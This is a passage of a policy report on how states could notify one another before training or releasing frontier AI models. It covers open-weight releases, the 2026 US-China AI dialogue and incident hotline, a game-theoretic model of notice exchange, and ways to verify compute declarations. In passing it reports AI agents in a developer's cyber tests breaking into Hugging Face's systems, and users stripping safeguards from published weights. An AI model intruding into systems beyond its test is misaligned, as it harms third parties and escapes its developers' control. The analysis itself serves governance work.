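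Governments could also use the time to prepare other defences. Bengio and colleagues list offline backups, networks divided so that an intruder cannot reach every part, and screening by companies that make DNA to order. A hospital might set up offline backups in three weeks, but a country without DNA screening could not introduce it that quickly. There is also little evidence on how well any of these measures work against harm from AI.

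Foreign testers would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for High capability. A notice should include results for a version trained this way, because refusal rates measure a safeguard that users can remove.

For the same reason, other states should ask for changes that still work after the weights are published. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences the developer adds later, although it may also weaken useful abilities. In the example run, 0.2% of the data is biological, and state C would have to ask for its removal before day 0, because the developer has to remove it before training. By day 95, the developer could comply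 only by training again, which would take another 90 days, or by keeping the weights private. The developer should therefore state in the notice before training whether it intends to publish the weights, an item missing from the specimen notice.

### Staged release and early testing

Two existing ideas would create time for testing. In a staged release, a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a model before publishing its weights, and can let auditors examine it fully first. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a "release gate", at which the developer's national regulator could eventually refuse to authorise a high-risk model after independent evaluation. Neither idea gives a foreign state the right to test the model or comment on its release, and no published proposal for open weights appears to.

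Foreign governments have tested an open-weight model before its weights were due to be published. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

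A foreign security agency could learn something useful by testing the hosted model in the four days before the weights were due. But the way Moonshot hosted the model meant the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. Their assessment mentions no notice from Moonshot or the Chinese government. They had time to test only because Moonshot had chosen to launch the hosted model before releasing the weights.

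Mistral, a French developer, left a longer gap. Mistral's *Changelog* records that Mistral Large 4 entered public preview on 6 October 2026, with the weights "coming soon". The company planned to release them on 27 October, 21 days later. In the meantime, cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days late.

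This gap was not an international notice, because Mistral announced the date to the public, chose who would test the less restricted version, and had no duty to wait for anyone's reply. The accounts of the launch do not name the governments involved or describe France informing other states. A government Mistral had not invited could try the preview like any other customer, but would have learned little about what the model could do with fewer restrictions.

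The model also changed during the gap. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral credited some of the improvement to its tests with governments and corporate users. A foreign agency that finished testing the preview in mid-October would have assessed a weaker model than the one people could download two weeks later. A treaty would have to require developers either to stop changing the model when the notice period starts or to give testers the final version and enough time to repeat their tests.

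### Does a model behind the frontier need a notice?

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and estimates of the lag vary.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Just under 7 months |
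| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had found open models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so the gap had narrowed by the time it tested GLM-5.2. It warns that its results support no conclusions about other abilities, so a government could not infer from them how far open models trail in biology, for example. The results also do not show whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

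The true lag may be longer. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same applied to Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

An open-weight model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists, depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Open-weight developers can argue that a model this far behind adds little danger, because attackers could already use something as good. A closed model of equal ability may have been on sale for months, but its developer could monitor its use and ban people who misused it, so the open model may be the first that criminals can use without those limits.

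OpenAI's Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in the company's tests. If someone published an equally capable model and users removed its safeguards, the same requests would succeed about twelve times as often (100% compared with 8.5%). This comparison is rough because an attacker can repeat a request. Still, the better a closed model's safeguards work, the more danger an open equivalent adds, so a developer that claims its safeguards are strong cannot easily claim that a later open release changes nothing.

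The argument is more convincing when a similar open model already exists. Kimi K3 came out about a month after GLM-5.2 and scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. That increase is modest, but such increases add up. Suppose a treaty exempted any release that raised the risk of a serious attack by less than 10%, and each new model raised it by 8%. After ten releases, the risk would have more than doubled (1.08^10 ≈ 2.2), and no notice would have been required. The treaty could avoid this by comparing each model with the last open model for which other states had received notice.

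The lag between closed and open models already gives defenders some warning, because when a closed model shows a new ability, they can expect an open model to match it within months. AISI calls this a preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. Many do not have that access, as Astra's limited release showed. A hospital in state C might know that an open equivalent was coming but be unable to find out which of its systems the model could attack. A notice with test results and a release date would help that hospital more than it would help a British bank with early access.

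A compute threshold would miss most of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, both below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them at a time. By the usual formula, its training would reach 10^25 FLOP only after about 32 trillion tokens, and 10^26 only after 320 trillion. A treaty would therefore need to make publishing weights the trigger for notice, probably with a minimum level of tested capability so that it did not cover every student project.

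### Who publishes weights, and what governments want

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on one widely used index, but acknowledges that Chinese open models score higher. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through an interface. American companies usually keep their best models closed and publish smaller ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

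Governments mostly want more open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish them, and China's plan for global AI governance, issued the same month, also promoted open-source development. The EU exempts freely licensed models from some of its rules unless they pose systemic risk. Mistral does not say in its documents whether Large 4 falls into that category, according to news.at. Large 4 may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence requires companies to get separate permission before offering the model as a service.

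### The case against a special notice

The reason for giving notice before publishing a model's weights is that neither the developer nor its government can cut off an attacker afterwards. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told reporters that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He meant this partly as an advantage, and said he was not comfortable living in a world without open weights. When an American order led Anthropic to cut off two models in June 2026, a hospital running its own copy of an open model would have kept its access.

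Open weights also help people who cannot afford to train such a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. With the weights, a small company can adapt a model to a minority language or use it to write medical notes without sending patients' records abroad. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run on GLM-5.2, compared with $85 on the closed models it matched. These lower prices benefit criminals as well as honest users in poorer countries.

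A three-week delay would do little harm to people who use open-weight models, and the advance notice may help poorer countries most. A six-month delay would be much harder to justify, because a model that was four months behind the frontier when finished would be about ten months behind when released.

Independent researchers would lose some time too. They use weights to find flaws that a developer missed, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on open models. A treaty could reduce this delay by giving researchers access during the notice period, which would also produce more findings for the notified states. But if the developer chose all the researchers, it could leave out its critics.

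Many open-weight developers suspect that safety rules protect their closed competitors. Cybernews reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings about existential risk as self-serving. A notice duty that applied only to open weights would lend this suspicion some support, since a closed developer could launch an equally capable model without waiting. The best reply is to require the same tests of both and add only a short wait before a developer publishes weights. During a 21-day wait, the frontier would advance roughly 0.8 points on Epoch AI's index at its recent pace. The developer could sell access through its own interface in the meantime, as Mistral did.

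Notice rules are harder to apply to small teams. Suppose five volunteers in five countries retrain Mistral Large 4 and publish the result. Any of the five countries could be the state of origin, and probably none of their governments would know about the project. If every modified copy required notice, foreign ministries would receive thousands of notices, and many volunteers would ignore the rule.

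The treaty could put the main duty to notify on the original developer, whose notice would report what the model can do without safeguards. That notice would also cover later copies whose only change was the removal of safeguards. A team that modified the model would need to give its own notice only if it added a dangerous ability that the original lacked. Hosting sites could ask for test results before accepting such a model, but the team could still share the files elsewhere.

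## Why rival states hesitate to notify each other

American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, so the United States and China would learn the most from each other's notices. They also risk the most by sending them, because the recipient could use the information to catch up or interfere.

### What a notice gives away

If state A's main rival receives the restricted version of the notice for the example run before day 0, it learns that A's developer has 100,000 chips working together, expects the model to approach a dangerous level of cyber ability, and plans to release it on day 150. With five months' warning, the rival could buy chips, copy the plan or start a larger run of its own, and a procedure meant to reduce danger would then have sped up the race.

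A notice can also expose weaknesses. If a Chinese developer declared a long run at 20% utilisation on Chinese-made chips, American officials could judge how well their export controls were working, which they now partly have to guess. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who thought in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A foreign intelligence service could also use the security entry in the specimen notice to judge how hard the model would be to steal.

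Satellites can already find most very large data centres, but a notice would reveal which training run a site was hosting and when. A saboteur who cut the power on day 80 might set the developer back only a few days, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. But a thief who knew that training ended on day 90 would know when to steal the finished version.

A state would find it difficult to hide military interest even by withholding notices. If it sends a notice for every civilian training run, and one of its large clusters then runs for three months without one, a rival may conclude that the armed forces are using the cluster. A notice that lists a defence laboratory among the planned testers would be a more direct clue.

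These drawbacks are easy to exaggerate. OpenAI said publicly on 7 August that Astra might be critically dangerous, and companies often advertise their chips and plans. A government whose companies are ahead may even want its rival to know. Staying silent is also risky, because a rival that knows nothing may assume the worst and race anyway. The harm from a notice depends on how much it adds to what rivals already learn from press releases and spies. The short public notice would add very little, while the restricted file would add a good deal.

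### An exception that could swallow the duty

Article 14 of the draft articles on transboundary harm lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. The International Law Commission meant the exception to be narrow. It expects a state that withholds details to be able to give at least a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm.

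This works reasonably well for a chemical plant, whose government can keep a formula secret and still tell the neighbours which gas might escape. With a frontier model, the information a state wants to keep secret is often what other states need to know about the danger. If a model can break into a hardened browser, the affected state needs to know, but the state of origin's intelligence agencies may want to use that capability. State A could also claim that the compute figure reveals its national lead, that the data is intellectual property and that the site is a security matter. It would then disclose only that a company plans to train a large model, which might affect computers abroad.

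Other states would struggle to challenge such a notice, because they would need to see the missing information to show that A had withheld it in bad faith. International judges have been reluctant to press governments for withheld information. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to give the Court certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

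The national security exception covers information, so a state that relies on it may shorten a notice but should not skip it. A government could still argue that the existence of a military training run is vital information. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by barring states from withholding the minimum contents of the short notice and requiring them to mark any other entry they leave blank for national security, so that the recipient can at least ask about it.

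### When sending a notice pays

A repeated game can show when a selfish government would keep notifying a rival. The following version uses numbers invented for illustration.

Two states exchange notices in rounds. A state gains *v* from each notice it receives and loses *c* by sending one. If a state omits a notice it owes, the other detects the omission with probability *q*, and detection ends the exchange for good. Each state values a payoff in the next round at *w* times the same payoff now, where *w* is between 0 and 1.

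If both always send, each gains *v* − *c* per round, and all future rounds together are worth *w*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) today. Leaving out one notice saves *c* now but destroys that future with probability *q*. Sending therefore pays if

*c* ≤ *q* × *w*(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)

which rearranges to

*w* ≥ *c* / [*vq* + *c*(1 − *q*)]

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 4, an honest exchange is worth 6 per round. If every omission is discovered, a state should send its notice as long as the next round matters at least 40% as much as this one. If only one omission in four is discovered, the next round has to matter at least 73% as much, because cheating will usually go undetected.

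| Case | *v* | *c* | *q* | Lowest weight at which sending pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every omission detected | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Half detected | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| A quarter detected | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| The same, for a leader that learns less from its rival | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| The same, with a shorter and cheaper notice | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The weight reflects both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a government sees an even chance that the exchange will soon end, either because of some other quarrel or because one side gains a lead so large that notices stop mattering. Its weight would then be at most 0.5, and with *v* = 10 and *c* = 4 it would send notices only if at least two-thirds of omissions were discovered. People who expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years tend to want notices most urgently,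 but if governments share that expectation, the exchange is harder to sustain.

The row for the leader describes the American position if Bessent is right about China's chips. But the two countries' models may be closer than their chips. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Stanford AI Index ratings that imply the best American model would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the best Chinese one. If the models are that close, each side has something to learn from the other.

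In the last row, shortening the notice lowers the required weight from 0.73 to 0.50. The shorter notice is half as useful as the full one, but its downside is only a quarter as large.

The game leaves out false accusations. A developer might finish a model just below the threshold, and the rival state might then complain that it received no notice, even though none was required. If one such mistake ended the exchange of notices, the exchange would not last long. The parties could instead suspend it for a round, though a milder penalty would also make cheating more attractive.

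### Why missile-launch notices lasted

Hostile states have given each other advance notice of missile launches for decades. Under an agreement signed in May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and is sent between permanent offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Russia and China signed an agreement on launch notices in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that began in 2002, calls for notices of missile and space launches. It has more than 140 members, but China is not one of them.

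Rival states have notified each other of missile launches even when relations were very bad. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. China gave the United States some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although Japan said it had received none.

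The sender's own safety explains much of this. A country that mistook a test for an attack might fire back within minutes, so the state that launches the missile has good reason to prevent that mistake. A notice also does the sender little harm, since it reveals nothing about the warhead's design, and satellites and radar would detect an unannounced launch anyway. In the game, a cost of 0.5 and a 95% chance of detection would lower the required weight to about 0.05, so even governments that expected almost nothing from the future would keep sending notices. The receiving state also has no right to consultations, so it cannot use the notice to delay the launch.

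Even so, the exchange has depended on reciprocity. In 2008, Russia suspended its notices under the Hague Code, complaining that the United States was not sending any. A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the warning never reached the radar operators, who thought the rocket might be a missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians realised their mistake.

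AI differs from missile launches in several ways that weaken the comparison. A foreign radar operator is unlikely to mistake a training run for an attack, so announcing one adds much less to the sender's safety. Satellite images may show the data centre but not what its chips are calculating. A missile launch takes minutes and is under state command, whereas a private company trains a model over months and may keep changing it. A useful notice about a model also has to give some indication of what the model will be able to do, which is closer to describing a missile's warhead than its flight path.

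A state has its own reason to warn a rival about large cyber tests, since the rival could mistake a test that went wrong for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company's servers in July, Chinese security officials might well have taken the intrusion for an American government operation. Advance notice of the developer's cyber tests, with a phone number for the people in charge, would have given them another explanation to check. A dishonest government could use such a notice to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient would still have to investigate.

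### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments moved closer to exchanging warnings, but not to giving each other advance notice. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state groups, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

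The dialogue took about four months to start. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations in September. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent afterwards described plans for an emergency hotline and named runaway agents among the main risks.

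After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published what they had agreed. In the two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House set the next exchange "by November 2026" and China set it "in November 2026". The Chinese text called the subject AI. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that the two leaders had agreed on the wording, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

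A Huxiu writer suspects that a near miss at sea prompted the deal. He cites a CNN report, published two days before the September talks, that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know of the case. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, so the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

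The plans Bessent described on 10 November for the next meeting, in Shenzhen, came closer to prior assessment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. Exchanging methods would help each government test its own companies' models, but neither would learn from it which model the other was about to release or how that model had scored.

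Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The details of the incident channel were still open on the day of the meeting, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* expected the two governments to settle them within days.

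It is unclear whether the separate round of the dialogue due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date. Washington could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

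### Incident warnings and advance notices

A hotline for incidents is useful, but it performs the emergency duty in the draft articles rather than the duty to notify in advance.

| | Incident warning | Prior notification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After something has gone wrong | Before training, testing or release |
| Contents | What happened, which systems it affects, whether it is still going on | Plans, expected abilities, safeguards |
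| Use to the recipient | Contain the damage and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | Repair systems and ask for changes |
| Sender's motive | Avoid retaliation | Receive the rival's notices in return |
| Between the US and China, November 2026 | Agreed in principle, details open | No agreement |

Warnings are much easier to agree on because the sender wants to give them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other if its AI agents accidentally entered sensitive infrastructure. A government in that position would be very keen to contact the other.

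A government would also have to know that an incident had happened before it could notify a rival. OpenAI took about nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests. If the victim had been Chinese, even a perfect hotline would have gone unused during that time unless Beijing had called first, and officials in Washington could then only have promised to find out what had happened.

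A warning can lead to advance notice later. If the two governments review an incident together and find that a test caused it, they may agree to announce similar tests. But they would have to negotiate that duty separately. For that reason, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system.

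### Designs for the channel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two proposals for such a channel. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary one that carries only factual, technical information about urgent incidents. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse would not count. If one government blamed the other for an attack, they would discuss it through other contacts.

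They argue that existing hotlines are too slow and too political. The defence telephone link between the US and China needs 48 hours' notice for a call, by which time agents like those at Hugging Face could have spread well beyond the first system they entered. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during the dispute over its balloon in 2023.

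To address these failures, the proposal would have civilian agencies run the line and exchange routine messages between emergencies. The State Department, which already hosts the American end of the missile-notice system, could run the American side with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, which would have the experts the ministry lacks.

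The other proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is a standing forum with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for incident notices
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and the agenda would cover both military and civilian matters. The precedent shows that regular, narrow talks can last, though politics can still interrupt them. China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives,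 visited Taiwan. Talks that included the armed forces could be cancelled in the same way, which is one reason why Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts. But a civilian channel would have been of limited use in a case like the cargo ship, where the people who needed to talk were in the military.

The two designs could be combined, with the voluntary channel serving as the forum's emergency line. Chinese negotiators may want something stricter. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people close to the Chinese side of the talks. Its agenda for November included how to grade risks, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

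| | Voluntary channel | Four-function dialogue | Agenda in Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Urgent technical warnings | Definitions, routine exchange, warnings and reviews | Risk grades and rules for reporting incidents |
| If a government stays silent | No penalty | The other could raise it in a review | Some consequence, still to be agreed |
| Room for advance notice | None at first, though the scope could grow | Possible as part of the routine exchange | None mentioned |

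A voluntary channel is quicker to set up than a mandatory one and harder to violate, so it gives neither side an excuse to walk out. But it would be least reliable when a government had something embarrassing to report. Mandatory reporting would fix that only if the other side could detect a failure to report, and both governments would first need companies to report to them. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country's domestic reporting is well developed, but they favor starting anyway.

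All three designs depend on a shared definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether that definition would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model is particularly awkward because the victim may suspect the government it is supposed to warn.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

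Some American officials worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both sides to fear the same dangers about equally, and they see signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the Trump administration's view of frontier risk, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

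Trump objects to rules more than to talks. He told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A hotline is compatible with that position, but a duty to consult China before an American company released a model almost certainly is not, even if China could not veto the release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

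Rival states also hesitate because they distrust each other. In September, three American institutions accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who believes these charges will not want to send Beijing a forecast of what the next American model can do.

Beijing's most concrete complaint is about chips. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*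 (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved after the meeting. A Chinese developer whose notice declared its chips and where it rented them would be helping the United States enforce those restrictions.

According to Huxiu, the main disagreement over the hotline is who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security, and China insists on reciprocity so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that when a journalist suggested in September that the new mechanism followed the American approach, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. China could hold both positions, but a UN procedure would send notices about the two governments' most sensitive models to many more recipients than either may want.

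Some Chinese experts suspect that safety measures are a way to slow China down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came first and restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory incident reports have not prevented innovation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports both speeches. Neither man ruled out cooperation on safety, and Gong's comparison would support a stricter channel for reporting incidents than the voluntary one.

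The two governments could meet some of these objections by changing what a notice contains. For the example run, state A could send its rival the training dates, a compute band such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the kinds of harm expected and a contact, and leave out the chips, the site and the forecast scores. State A would risk less by sending this notice, but the rival would lose details it could use to check whether the notice is plausible, and would have to find other evidence or take state A's word.

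## Checking that notices are true and complete

A state that wants to verify state A's notice needs to check whether the run took place as described, whether A's developers trained anything else without declaring it, and whether the safety assessment is sound. Proving one of these does not prove the others. Even if inspectors confirmed that the example run used exactly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer could have trained a second model in another building, and the declared model might still be able to attack hospitals. A perfect list of A's data centres would not show what developers had trained there or how dangerous the resulting models were.

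*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. It argues that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden runs, a cheating government would hide its run, and better audits of declared runs would not raise the chance of catching it.

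### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | Whether the declared figures agree with one another | Moderate: outsiders read company files | Yes, though a careful forger could make the figures agree |
| Inventories of chips and data centres | Who could carry out a large run | Low: mostly sales records and addresses | Partly |
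| Satellite images and energy use | Where large sites are, their rough size and whether they are running | Very low for images, higher for electricity records | Yes, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | High | Yes, but not continuously |
| Records kept by hardware | What the chips computed | High, unless the technology hides trade secrets | No, only early versions exist |
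| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know, including plans | Low for the company, high for the person who reports | Yes, but unpredictably |

### Checking a declared run

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest comparing a developer's own compute estimate with the regulator's estimate from energy use. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. The developer of the example run would have to understate its compute by a factor of 3.1 to bring it below 10^26 FLOP. That gap is larger than the usual error but too small to prove a lie, so an official would have to ask for the figures behind each estimate.

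A cloud provider can supply evidence that the developer does not control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the cloud provider checks the notice before giving access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. In the example run, the provider in state B could confirm the number of chips and the rental dates. But Erben and colleagues point out that this data gives only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

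Inspectors could test the developer's account more directly by rerunning parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would rerun the steps between two copies to see whether they got the same result. Suppose the developer saves a copy every hour, dividing the example run into 2,160 segments, and 10% of the segments did not happen as declared. Inspectors who rerun 22 segments chosen at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). On a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips, each rerun would take about 100 hours, and all 22 would take 92 days, slightly longer than the training itself. Inspectors would have to start during the run to finish before release. Reruns also cannot show what else the chips did, so Baker and colleagues would combine them with sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power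 use. They warn that this combination still has unsolved technical problems.

On-site inspection is more familiar, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count the chips and trace the cables during a visit, but cannot tell what the chips will compute later.

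Chips that kept secure records of their own activity would fill that gap. According to Erben and colleagues, the technology is not available yet, and using it widely would require governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers to work together. Experts disagree about whether it could ever work between rival states. Estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

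### Finding a run that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. Researchers at Epoch AI look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that also relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

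The method also works in a rival state. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. The researchers inferred that one building was operating from the motion blur of its cooling fans and the cars parked outside. They estimated that by August 2026 the site used 170 megawatts (MW) and had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about four-fifths that of the example cluster. They also had to work out which chips Huawei was using. An analyst who assumed H100s, which need roughly one kilowatt each, would have estimated 170,000 of them and overstated the site's computing power by a factor of two.

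Nobody outside government has a complete map of the world's AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 MW, a tenth of what the example cluster would need. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they have the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels. They also cannot rule out that a state could hide a much larger site if it tried. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites.

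Chip sales offer another way to check notices. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters like the one in the example, although nothing suggests that one owner has them all. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

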